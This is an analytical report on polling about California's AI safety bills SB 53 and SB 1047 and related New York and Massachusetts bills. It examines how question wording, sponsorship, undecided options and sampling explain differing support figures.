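| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 70% | 24% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 81% | 9% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 82% | 6% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 69% | 17% |

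Weighted by group size, these figures average to the published totals of 70% and 18%. The Market Optimists are the only group in which Republicans outnumber Democrats, and they are among the most likely to work in technology. *California AI Compass* calls the preference for strong laws bipartisan, but the party figures in its text are for a different question. Fifty-five per cent of Republicans and 64% of Democrats thought that AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

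The AI Compass also offers rough evidence that people can find the industry's case persuasive and still support regulation. Respondents heard five messages about AI policy, including one from the industry's point of view. The Hopeful Regulators rated that message 75% convincing on average, yet 70% of them favoured strong laws.

In the same exercise, support for privacy rules rose from 81% to 86% over the course of the survey, and support for civil rights protections rose from 73% to 80%. Three of the five messages were the researchers' own arguments, and only one is identified as the industry's, so the increases mainly show that people who hear more arguments for a policy tend to like it a bit more. The report overstates the result when it concludes that knowledge reinforces support for regulation.

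Small changes in wording had larger effects. When the researchers asked some respondents how important it was for America to advance AI, the share calling it important exceeded the share calling it unimportant by 20 points. The gap was 35 points when the question added "before China does". Opponents of state AI laws often argue that regulation would hand the lead to China, so a poll on SB 53 that included this argument could easily have found less support than one that didn't.

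### Whom did voters trust to regulate AI?

The third survey took place entirely after SB 53 had become a transparency bill. Politico ran it with the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, two research centres at the University of California, Berkeley. The polling firm Verasight supplied the sample of 1,445 registered voters, and interviews ran from 28 July to 12 August.

*California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), a Politico newsletter story reposted on a blog, reported that 58% of Republicans but only 43% of Democrats would trust US tech companies to make good policy decisions about developing and regulating AI. Republicans trusted the federal government about as much (59%), while Democrats were much more likely to trust the state government or their own party.

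This is compatible with the AI Compass, in which just 18% of Californians preferred to leave matters to the companies, because the two polls measured different things. In the Politico poll, the Republican figures for companies and the federal government add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have rated each institution separately, and at least 17% of Republicans trusted both. Someone can trust companies to give sensible advice about regulation and still want a law that binds them. The AI Compass made people choose, and most chose the law.

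The Politico results suggest that Republicans could have doubted a bill like SB 53 as much because they distrusted the state government as because they opposed the regulation. Voters who trust Washington under President Trump and distrust Sacramento have a reason to prefer federal rules, whatever those rules contain. The story doesn't report how many Republicans trusted the state government, so the size of this effect is unknown.

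Amy Lerman, who directs the Possibility Lab, said that neither party, the state nor the federal government got above 50% when the poll asked voters whom they trusted to regulate AI. The AI Compass found that 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not, while 32% trusted the federal government and 64% did not. Focus group participants mostly blamed lobbying for their distrust, and several wanted legislators to prove that they were independent of the industry.

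This could count for or against the transparency design, and no poll asked voters about it. Published safety protocols let outsiders check a company's conduct without relying entirely on a regulator they don't trust. But SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and keeps incident reports confidential, which may not reassure voters who expect officials to side with the industry.

Living near the AI industry doesn't seem to have made people more opposed to regulating it. In *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI*, Klaus and Baldassare (2025) pointed out notable differences between the San Francisco Bay Area and the rest of the state. In the Carnegie survey, for example, 61% of employed Bay Area residents expected to use AI more at work, the highest share of any region. Yet views on putting safety before innovation varied little by region. In the AI Compass, 75% of registered voters in the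 Bay Area backed strong laws, compared with 63% in Sacramento.

### Which dangers did people have in mind?

SB 53 deals only with catastrophes, and Californians were mostly worried about other AI risks. Carnegie's researchers asked respondents which risks on a list concerned them most. Privacy came first at 72%, followed by spam and fraud at 65% and misinformation at 64%. Only 38% chose the use of AI to help build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers SB 53 addresses.

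The 38% understates concern about the risks in SB 53, which also covers major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Sixty-one per cent of respondents chose cybersecurity harms and 56% chose loss of human control of AI. Some of them were surely thinking of stolen passwords, or of having too little say over software that affects them, so these figures don't show support for the statute's definitions either.

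The AI Compass used a different list and found the same order of priorities. Sixty-four per cent were concerned about deepfakes, 59% about disinformation and 58% about intrusions on their privacy, compared with 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The policies TechEquity highlights as popular match these concerns: privacy protection (81%), civil rights protection (73%) and rules against discrimination (73%). None of them is in SB 53. *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2025), a Public Policy Institute of California survey released at the end of the year, covered the spread of AI alongside job security and housing costs.

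A supporter of SB 53 could reply that people don't need to rank a danger first to want protection from it. Few people would name plane crashes as their top worry, but most want aircraft inspected. Low concern may also reflect low awareness. Klaus and colleagues say they would need more information to tell whether respondents had weighed the weapons risk and discounted it or had heard little about it.

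The ranking still limits what the general results show about support for SB 53. When 70% of Californians said they wanted strong laws on AI, many were probably thinking of deepfakes, data collection and lost jobs. An accurate poll question about SB 53 would have had to mention mass casualties and billion-dollar disasters. That might have raised support, because the stakes sound so high, or lowered it, because the danger sounds remote.

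## How did SB 1047 poll in 2024, and why did its polls disagree?

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least nine times between May and September 2024, and support ranged from 28% to 82%. The polls disagreed mainly because supporters and opponents described the bill so differently that respondents were effectively judging different laws. The range is too wide to be explained by opinion shifting over the summer, even on a bill that few people had followed.

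### The supporters' description

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director helped to write the bill, paid for the first poll, according to the magazine The American Prospect. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely California voters by phone and online, in English and Spanish, from 18 to 22 May. In its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% supported the proposal, including 55% who supported it strongly.

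Respondents read a three-sentence description that didn't name SB 1047. As described, companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The Attorney General could hold the company accountable if it failed to do either. Matthew Shelter's 2025 account of the RAISE Act covers the same steps in the same order, so Beacon Research may well have borrowed the template.

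This is a fair summary of SB 1047's main duties, but it leaves out the outside audits and new state agency that the bill included at the time, and gives no reason to oppose the bill. Binder then told respondents more about the bill's core provisions, and support rose to 82%. The memo doesn't reproduce the extra information or mention any opposing arguments, so the increase is weak evidence of how support would hold up in a debate.

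In September, with the bill awaiting Newsom's decision, its co-sponsor Economic Security Project Action paid YouGov to put almost the same text to 1,136 registered voters nationwide, interviewed from 11 to 13 September. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. When YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no other option, 80% chose "sign it" and 20% chose "reject it".

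Forcing people to choose raised opposition more than support, although forced choices have a reputation for inflating support. The "sign it" share was 2 points higher than support on the first question, and the "reject it" share was 8 points higher than opposition. If nobody who already had an opinion switched sides, four out of five undecided people chose rejection when they had to pick. That is plausible, because people who know little about a proposal often prefer to leave things as they are. The poll's bigger weaknesses were the one-sided text that everyone had just read and the use of voters in other states as evidence about a California bill.

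In its press release on the poll, Economic Security Project Action said the national results echoed Binder's. That was to be expected, since the two firms used nearly the same wording. The release also called Binder's unnamed proposal "the bill" and described the 66% who distrusted tech companies on safety as "over two-thirds", a slight overstatement.

The release also cited a poll in which 75% of Latino voters in California supported SB 1047. Latino Community Foundation (2024) summarizes that poll, for which BSP Research interviewed 902 voters. The summary covers AI regulation only in general terms and gives neither the SB 1047 result nor the question, so the 75% is hard to interpret.

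### The AI Policy Institute's July poll

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,000 Californians online on 9 July and took a fairer approach by giving them arguments for and against the bill. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports that 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

The question described SB 1047 as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. Supporters, it went on, worried that future models could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Opponents thought the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. (Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to use and modify.)

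AIPI gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, which is wide for a poll of 1,000 people. The sample must have needed heavy weighting, which left it about as precise as a random sample of 355. The result is consistent with a true figure anywhere from 54% to 64%.

AIPI had a stake in the result. Its press release on the survey, *New Poll*, gives the organisation's core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. The release calls the 59% an "overwhelming majority", as does *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), where the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, published the poll. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one, but more than a fifth of the sample had no opinion.

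The release also appears to misstate support for making companies test large models, giving 73% where the published results show 67%. The provisions that received 73% were one on cybersecurity and one on emergency shutdown. The error is small, but it favours the sponsor, so the published results are the better source.

### The Chamber of Commerce's poll

Opponents of SB 1047 released their own poll in August, the only one of the nine in which more people opposed the bill than supported it. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

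Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect identified the sponsor as the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber was already leading a coalition against the bill when the interviews began, according to its newsletter that day (CalChamber, 2024). It promoted the poll just before the legislature's final votes. Politico's California newsletter reported the result before the Chamber published the full questions.

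Respondents read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California, but the question did not mention safety.

The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and parts of it do have some basis there. When the poll was taken, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Wiener removed the division on 15 August, three days after the interviews ended, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Fines in the tens of millions were also possible, since the maximum for a repeat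 violation comes to $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing.

The phrase about startups is much harder to defend. No company that could afford to reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold is small in the ordinary sense. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis found that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups that wanted to train large models. The penalties were for harm or imminent danger from a model whose developer had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry practice, not for disobeying officials.

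The order of the questions also helped the opponents. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, at a time when the state had only about 18 million jobs. In the next question, on SB 1047, they read that the bill might drive the industry away. The methods note in *Californians and Their Government* (2024), a survey from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), lists question order, wording and timing among the things that can affect results.

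Rosenblatt's summary describes likely voters as greatly concerned that bills like SB 1047 would harm innovation and jobs, but none of the memo's five questions asked whether they were concerned about this. Respondents read the argument in the question and then said whether they supported the bill.

Senator Wiener called the question the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen and said that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The question did misdescribe the bill, but it wasn't quite a push poll, in which campaigners spread damaging claims to large numbers of voters under the pretence of a survey and have little interest in the answers. Bold Decision ran a real survey with a loaded question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that it was surprising the question produced only 46% opposition. More than a quarter of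 respondents still supported the bill.

### A question written by both sides

Critics also had reason to complain about the supporters' polls. Binder's respondents read about a danger and a remedy but no drawbacks. AIPI's July question included the opposing case but made it less appealing by having opponents accuse the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". It also described liability as applying only to companies whose carelessness had caused a catastrophe, and few people would want to protect such companies.

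AIPI responded to criticism of the earlier polls with a new one. Its director, Daniel Colson, agreed on the questions with an opponent, Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post sympathetic to the bill, called this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study designed jointly by people who disagree.

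The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online on 13 and 14 September. According to its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill, 25% opposed it, and about 13% took neither side.

The joint question described the bill in drier terms than the July one, listing safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and civil actions by the Attorney General. Respondents then read the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. They read the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons last.

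Support was 3 points higher than in July and opposition 5 points higher, both within the margin of error. This is fairly good evidence that AIPI's July majority didn't depend on the phrases that favoured supporters. It isn't conclusive, because two months of publicity might have raised support by about as much as the fairer wording lowered it.

The agreement between Colson and Ball covered the questions, but AIPI's release doesn't mention any role for Ball in the sample or the weighting. As in July, AIPI weighted the results by education, gender, race, engagement with surveys and 2020 vote. It did not weight by age, so a sample with too few older people could have skewed the results by an unknown amount in either direction, even if the questions were fair.

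The first joint question also left out the Chamber's main argument, that companies and jobs would leave the state. Later questions in the poll gave opponents more room, and the supporters' lead shrank:

- When voters chose between longer arguments, including the opponents' view that long-term risks were a matter for the national government, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents.
- When they read who was on each side, along with the claim that the bill would burden startups and stifle innovation, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents.

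The lead was 37 points on the first question and 15 points on the one with the names. Some of the drop probably came from the names, since the listed opponents included Nancy Pelosi, who carries weight with Democrats. "Which side do you agree with more?" is also a harder question than "do you support this bill?", so the 48% doesn't mean that 14% of voters had stopped supporting SB 1047. But AIPI's headline used the most favourable of the three results, and a campaign against the bill would have looked more like the third question than the first.

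The best check on AIPI's sample is a poll that neither side ran. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), California State University, Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona surveyed 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September, mostly about the coming elections. USC's *State poll* (2024), announced on 30 September, the day after the veto, reported that 56.9% supported SB 1047 and 14.7% opposed it. USC's release summarises the bill as making developers of advanced models adopt safety measures but does not quote the question, so it isn't clear whether respondents read any opposing arguments. If they didn't, the result suggests that AIPI's panel leaned towards the bill.

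### How the phrases move answers

The wording of four of the polls is public and differs in ways that are easy to see side by side:

| | Binder, May | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the "most powerful AI systems" | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
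| What they must do | "test for safety risks before releasing them" | "conduct safety tests" | "implement orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certification |
| Dangers of AI | Financial system, power grid, biological weapons | Cyber attacks, biological weapons (supporters' view) | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons (supporters' view) |
| Drawbacks of the bill | None | Red tape, lost innovation, harm to small developers (opponents' view) | Loss of companies, investment and jobs ("some say") | Concentrated power, harm to open-source AI (opponents' view) |
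| Support | 77% | 59% | 28% | 62% |

Naming biological weapons gives people a specific disaster to prevent, and a safety test sounds like a small burden by comparison. Binder's text presented the danger as something a test might reveal, while both AIPI questions attributed the warning to supporters, which leaves room for doubt. The questions also mentioned few other concerns, which matters because biological weapons came well behind privacy and fraud in the Carnegie survey of 2025. No pollster seems to have asked about SB 1047 both with and without mentioning the weapons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

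Support for AI rules depends partly on distrust of large companies, and Binder found that only 25% of likely voters trusted the companies developing AI to focus on safety. The Chamber's question named startups instead, which makes the burden seem to fall on small firms that few people have reason to distrust. It also used "bureaucrats", a word with negative connotations, where Binder's text named the elected Attorney General.

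AIPI's July poll gives a rough idea of how much support a bill loses by creating a new agency, even when the agency is described in friendly language. Seventy-four per cent of respondents supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, but only 53% supported the Frontier Model Division that would oversee compliance. Most of the difference was in "not sure" answers, which rose from 20% to 34%, while opposition rose from 5% to 13%. Apparently many people wanted the rules but had no view on who should enforce them. The Chamber's description was mostly about the agency and its fines, so it presented the less popular part of the bill as the whole.

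Presenting arguments from both sides lowers support because it gives people with only a mild preference a reason for doubt. The same 1,000 respondents favoured the whole bill by 59% to 20% straight after reading arguments for and against it, then favoured its central requirement by 74% to 5% when asked about it without any arguments. That 74% is close to Binder's 77%, although the two pollsters used different samples. Part of the 15-point difference between support for the requirement and support for the bill may reflect a real difference in opinion, since someone can like a requirement and dislike the bill around it. But 70% also supported liability, one of the provisions that companies fought hardest, so unpopular provisions probably don't explain the whole gap.

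A "not sure" option has the largest effect when people haven't heard of the bill. In July, AIPI asked respondents whether Newsom should sign SB 1047 if it passed, and 52% said he should, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure. YouGov asked almost the same question without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose signing and 20% chose rejecting. Leaving the unsure group out of AIPI's figures gives a split of 79% to 21%. The polls differed much more in how many people had an opinion than in which way opinion leaned. The match is this close partly by luck, because one sample was Californian and the other national, and the respondents had read different descriptions.

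The other extreme is a question with a comfortable middle answer. In July AIPI asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. Sixty per cent chose "just right" and 14% chose "too aggressive", although 20% of the same respondents had opposed the bill earlier in the poll. Some of those opponents may have wanted a stricter bill. Others, along with many of the 22% who had no opinion on the bill, probably chose the middle answer because it was the least committal.

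Adding a condition to a question can also change the answer. The Chamber's poll asked whether policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal or the state level, and voters preferred federal action by 51% to 25%. The joint poll asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing or leave the matter to Washington, and voters preferred California by 47% to 34%. Many Californians would apparently rather have one national law but don't want to wait for it. Rosenblatt's memo presented the preference for federal policy as a reason to oppose SB 1047, but that would follow only if voters expected Congress to act.

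### How much of the disagreement was wording?

The table below covers six of the nine polls. One is a second AIPI poll, which surveyed 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August and is described in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or neutral, because their number depended partly on the answer options each pollster offered.

| Poll | Population | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral | Support among those who took a side |
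|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| AIPI, early August | California voters | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | California likely voters | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | US registered voters | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | California likely voters | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
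| USC, September | California likely voters | 57% | 15% | 28% | 79% |

The table leaves out Binder's poll, the Latino Community Foundation's poll and a third AIPI poll from late August because Binder's memo and the reports of the other two don't give the share opposed. Including Binder's 77%, support among Californians ranged from 28% to 77% when pollsters simply asked for an opinion on the bill. Chance accounts for at most about 5 points of that 49-point gap.

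There is strong evidence that the polls disagreed mainly because of their wording. Binder and YouGov used nearly the same text, and their results differed by one point despite different populations, methods and dates. In early August, AIPI's second poll found 65% in favour, while the Chamber's poll, which was worded differently and began four days later, found 28%. Both surveyed about a thousand people online, and nothing happened in those four days that could explain a 37-point drop.

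Wording does not explain all of the differences, though. Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% in a poll that The American Prospect reported at the end of that month, even though the July and late-August questions opened with the same description of the bill. The 11-point rise could reflect publicity, changes in who answered the surveys, or chance, especially given the wide margins of error.

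If up to 11 points of the 49-point gap came from causes like these, wording and question design explain at least 38 points, or a little over three-quarters. If chance was the only other cause, they explain about 90%. These estimates are rough because no pollster gave the competing descriptions to random halves of one sample, which would settle the question.

The estimate also depends heavily on the Chamber's poll. Without it, Californian support ranged from 57% to 77%. After the same allowance of 11 points, wording is certain to explain only 9 points of that 20-point gap. It probably explains more, since support among AIPI's July respondents was 15 points higher when they judged the bill's main requirement without the arguments.

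## Was support in 2025 higher than support for SB 1047?

Support was nominally higher in 2025. Beacon Research found 84% support for the RAISE Act that May, more than any published topline for SB 1047. But the size of the lead depends on which 2024 poll is used for comparison. It is 2 points over the 82% that David Binder Research got after telling Californians more about SB 1047, and 56 points over the 28% in the Chamber of Commerce's poll.

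The table below lists the main polls from both years. Nobody published a poll on SB 53, so the Californian rows for 2025 use two general questions about AI rules. Carnegie California (2025) asked about a statement on safety tests and plans, and TechEquity asked respondents to choose between strong laws and trust in companies.

| Poll | State | Population | Sponsor | What the question described | Opposing arguments | "Not sure" option | Support / oppose |
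|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, May 2024 | California | Likely voters | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Testing before release, safeguards, Attorney General | No | Unclear | 77% / not published |
| AIPI, July 2024 | California | Californians | AIPI | Safety tests, liability | Yes | Yes | 59% / 20% |
| AIPI, early August 2024 | California | Voters | AIPI | SB 1047 as then written | Unclear | Apparently | 65% / 25% |
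| Bold Decision, August 2024 | California | Likely voters | Chamber of Commerce | New agency, fines on startups | Yes, and none in favour | "Neutral" instead | 28% / 46% |
| YouGov, September 2024 | All states | Registered voters | Economic Security Project Action | Testing before release, safeguards, Attorney General | No | Yes | 78% / 12% |
| YouGov, second question | All states | Same people | Same | Whether Newsom should sign | No | No | 80% / 20% |
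| AIPI and Ball, September 2024 | California | Likely voters | AIPI | Protocols, audits, state board, lawsuits | Yes | Apparently | 62% / 25% |
| USC, September 2024 | California | Likely voters | A Cal State Long Beach research centre | Safety measures | Unclear | Apparently | 57% / 15% |
| Beacon, May 2025 | New York | Registered voters | Not disclosed | Testing before release, safeguards, Attorney General | Unclear | Apparently | 84% / 8% |
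| TechEquity, spring 2025 | California | Adults | TechEquity | Strong laws, or trust in companies | Only as the other option | Apparently | 70% / 18% |
| Carnegie, summer 2025 | California | Adults | Carnegie California | Required safety tests and plans | No | Unclear | 77% / not given |

### The 25-point gap

Someone who wanted to argue that the newer bill was more popular could compare Beacon's 84% with the 59% that the AI Policy Institute found for SB 1047 in July 2024. The gap is 25 points. To see whether chance could have produced it, we need the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that random sampling alone would create between two polls of equally supportive populations. If *p* is the share in favour and *n* the number of respondents, it is:

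√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.84 × 0.16/1,002 + 0.59 × 0.41/1,000) = 0.019

The standard error is 1.9 points, and the observed gap is about 13 times as large. A gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula assumes simple random samples, so it understates the uncertainty in both polls. The pollsters' own margins are larger, at 3.5 points for Beacon and 5.2 for AIPI. Independent margins combine as √(3.5² + 5.2²), or 6.3 points, which puts the gap between 19 and 31 points.

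AIPI's margin of error is wide because of its weighting. The Economic Security Project Action toplines give YouGov's rule, which multiplies the margin by √(1 + CV²), where CV measures how unequal the respondents' weights are. YouGov's CV was 0.37, which added about 7% to its margin. Under the same rule, AIPI's margin implies a CV of about 1.3, so a few respondents must have counted for many times as much as others. This is a good reason for caution about the 59%, but it is far from enough to account for the gap.

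Sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the two polls, but that doesn't mean voters preferred the narrower bill. The difference could also come from a change in the question or in the people who answered it.

A narrower design can raise support only if voters know about it. Unless Beacon's question gave much more detail than Shelter's article, Beacon's respondents approved of a testing law without knowing that its design was narrower.

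### Leaving out the undecided

One obvious difference between the two polls is the number of people without an opinion. About 8% of Beacon's respondents took neither side, against 22% of AIPI's in July 2024. Counting only the people who took a side puts the polls on a more equal footing:

| Poll | Calculation | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon, RAISE Act | 84 / (84 + 8) | 91% |
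| YouGov, SB 1047, support or oppose | 78 / (78 + 12) | 87% |
| YouGov, SB 1047, sign or reject | 80 / (80 + 20) | 80% |
| AIPI, July, SB 1047 | 59 / (59 + 20) | 75% |
| AIPI, early August, SB 1047 | 65 / (65 + 25) | 72% |

Beacon's lead over the July poll falls from 25 points to about 17, so the difference in the number of undecided people accounts for roughly a third of it. The lead over the August poll stays at 19 points, because that poll had almost as few undecided people as Beacon's.

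YouGov's 80% needed no adjustment because its second question had no "not sure" option. But most undecided respondents apparently chose "reject" when they had to pick, whereas Beacon seems to have let people decline to choose. The 87% from YouGov's first question is therefore the fairer comparison for Beacon.

Leaving out undecided respondents also assumes that they would have split the same way as everyone else, and YouGov's result gives some reason to doubt that. If the undecided respondents in the Beacon and July AIPI polls had split four to one against each bill, support would have been about 86% for the RAISE Act and 63% for SB 1047, which brings the gap back up to 22 points.

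The arguments in AIPI's question probably matter more, since the same respondents were more supportive of the bill's provisions when they judged them without arguments. Among those who took a side, support for the eight provisions ranged from 80% for the new state division to 94% for requiring safety measures. Beacon's 91% would rank third, behind safety measures and emergency shutdown (92%). Parts of a bill and a whole bill aren't directly comparable either, but a pollster looking for a number as high as Beacon's could have found one for SB 1047 in 2024.

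### The closest match

The most useful comparison is between Beacon's poll and YouGov's, because their descriptions of the bills were so alike. Shelter's account of the RAISE Act and YouGov's text on SB 1047 include the same tests before release, reasonable safeguards and role for the Attorney General, and both give disruption of the power grid as an example of catastrophic harm.

The questions differ in smaller ways. YouGov mentioned biological weapons and the financial system, while Shelter mentioned automated crime. YouGov also first told people that the California bill could have national effects because so many AI companies were based there, which gave voters in other states some reason to care. Beacon apparently used the RAISE Act's name. If the question spelled it out, people read the words "responsible", "safety" and "education" before they read what the bill did, whereas YouGov called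 SB 1047 only "the bill".

When the polls describe the bills in roughly similar terms, the gap in support is 6 points (84% against 78%) instead of 25. The margin of error on that gap is about 3.6 points, based on the two published margins and adjusted for the high support in both polls, so the difference would be between 2 and 10 points if both samples were random. Opposition was 8% in one poll and 12% in the other. Binder's California poll, which used nearly the same text as YouGov's, found 77% support, which also points to the smaller gap.

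If Shelter's article describes Beacon's question accurately, voters who heard about the same kind of rule in two different years and places supported it at about the same rate, within a few points. Matching the description removes about three-quarters of the gap with AIPI's poll, which is hard to explain if the bill's design caused the gap. Because both questions apparently described testing, this comparison can't measure how much voters liked the transparency design, and the remaining 6 points can't be attributed to it.

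### Where the other six points could come from

Besides the bill, the YouGov and Beacon polls differed in at least their state, panel and sponsor, and a year of AI news separated them. The 6-point difference is the net result, so some of these factors may have raised support while others lowered it.

The change in support from 2024 to 2025 is easiest to check in surveys by the Program for Public Consultation, which repeated its questions. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) covers a national survey from July 2025, and CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, compared the answers with those from 2024. Support for letting the government audit AI programs went from 77% to 78%, and support for making companies disclose training data on request went from 72% to 74%. Support for a third proposal, which was 81% in 2024, "barely changed".

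These questions were about AI that makes decisions affecting people, such as who gets a loan, not about catastrophes. But the answers don't suggest that a year of headlines made Americans much keener on regulation. The Californian figures don't suggest a rise either, since 77% supported the proposal in Binder's 2024 poll and 77% supported the tests and plans in Carnegie's 2025 poll. That match is partly luck, because one poll covered likely voters and the other covered all adults.

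Support can also rise quickly. AIPI's second poll, in early August 2024, seems to have covered the same provisions as its first, about four weeks earlier. Support rose from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 83% for cybersecurity rules, from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown, and from 70% to 80% for liability. If AIPI's results could move 9 or 10 points in a month, a 6-point difference between two pollsters in different years doesn't need a special explanation.

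New York votes heavily Democratic, which could account for 3 to 5 points of Beacon's lead over YouGov's national poll. In the Maryland data, 83% of people in "very blue" states backed audits, compared with 78% nationally, and 77% backed disclosure of training data, compared with 74%. But California is also very Democratic, and Binder's result there was a point lower than YouGov's national one.

The only survey that asked the same questions in California and New York is too small for a reliable comparison. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 about 18 proposals. With around 100 people per state, the margin of error for each state would be about 10 points.

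The way pollsters recruit their panels is a more technical problem. Mercer (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined an online survey of 11,114 people who had signed up to take surveys for rewards. Seven per cent said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. In an earlier Pew study, the figure was 8% for similar samples and 1% to 2% for panels recruited by random sampling.

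This is agreement bias, and it affects "support" answers as well as "yes" answers. In Pew Research Center (2020), 78% of bogus respondents said they approved of President Trump's performance, and 84% said they approved of the health care law he had tried to repeal.

The effect of this bias on Beacon's figure depends on how many of its respondents would support anything. If 7% would, and YouGov's sample had no such people, support among Beacon's genuine respondents would be (84 − 7) / 0.93, or about 83%, so the bias would explain only 1 of the 6 points. Mercer's trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18% of respondents as bogus. If 18% of Beacon's sample had been automatic supporters, support among the rest would be about 80%, and most of the gap with YouGov would be gone.

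If both panels had the same share of automatic supporters, though, the bias would make gaps between polls look smaller than they are. It raises a low figure more than a high one, because more of the genuine respondents in a low-scoring poll disagree. If the share were 7%, the bias would account for 3 points of AIPI's 59% and only 1 point of Beacon's 84%, so it can't explain the 25-point gap between them.

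The order of the answers matters too. Across 13 questions, Mercer found that an answer did 7 points better on average when it came first than when the order was reversed. YouGov's document puts "support or oppose" in brackets, which usually means that half the sample saw "oppose" first. If Beacon always listed "support" first, that could have added 3 or 4 points to its support figure.

The last difference is in the sponsors, and its effect is the hardest to quantify. Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored SB 1047, and Beacon's client, if it had one, is unknown. The wording seems to have favoured the bill in both cases, so sponsorship probably mattered more for which results were published. If sponsors withheld mediocre results more often in one state than in the other, no calculation on the published figures could correct the effect on the comparison.

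## How do voters rate disclosure rules on their own, and do they prefer them to stronger ones?

The poll that came closest to testing support for a transparency law by itself was in Massachusetts, where legislators spent the summer of 2026 debating a bill much like SB 53. The MassINC Polling Group, a Boston firm, interviewed 1,264 registered voters about the bill's contents between 23 June and 1 July. Anthropic paid for the poll, which covers a different state and came a year after the debates in California and New York.

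The sample is better than most of those described so far. MassINC drew names from the state's voter file and contacted people by phone, text message and online, so the poll didn't depend on people who sign up to take surveys for rewards. The margin of error after weighting is 3.7 points, about the same as for a random sample of 700 people.

### What Massachusetts voters read

In MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), which gives the full question wording, 75% supported the package of proposed rules, 13% opposed it and 12% had no opinion. Respondents read that the largest AI companies would have to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and face penalties if they didn't comply. The question then listed the risks, from biological weapons to events causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, but didn't mention any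 drawbacks of the rules.

The next question matches the enacted laws even more closely. Respondents were told that New York, California and other states had adopted rules requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to officials, and were asked about "similar requirements in Massachusetts". Seventy-nine per cent were in favour and 12% against. The question didn't mention testing, safeguards or a ban on release, so 79% is the best available measure of support for a law that only requires disclosure.

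In the Massachusetts poll, 87% of people who took a side favoured the disclosure law, the same share that YouGov found in 2024 when it described SB 1047 as a testing law. So a disclosure law seems to be about as popular as a testing law when neither question gives the arguments against it. But the context probably raised the Massachusetts figure, because respondents had just read about mass casualties and were told that other states already have such a rule, which makes it sound normal. About four in five had heard little or nothing about the legislature's plans.

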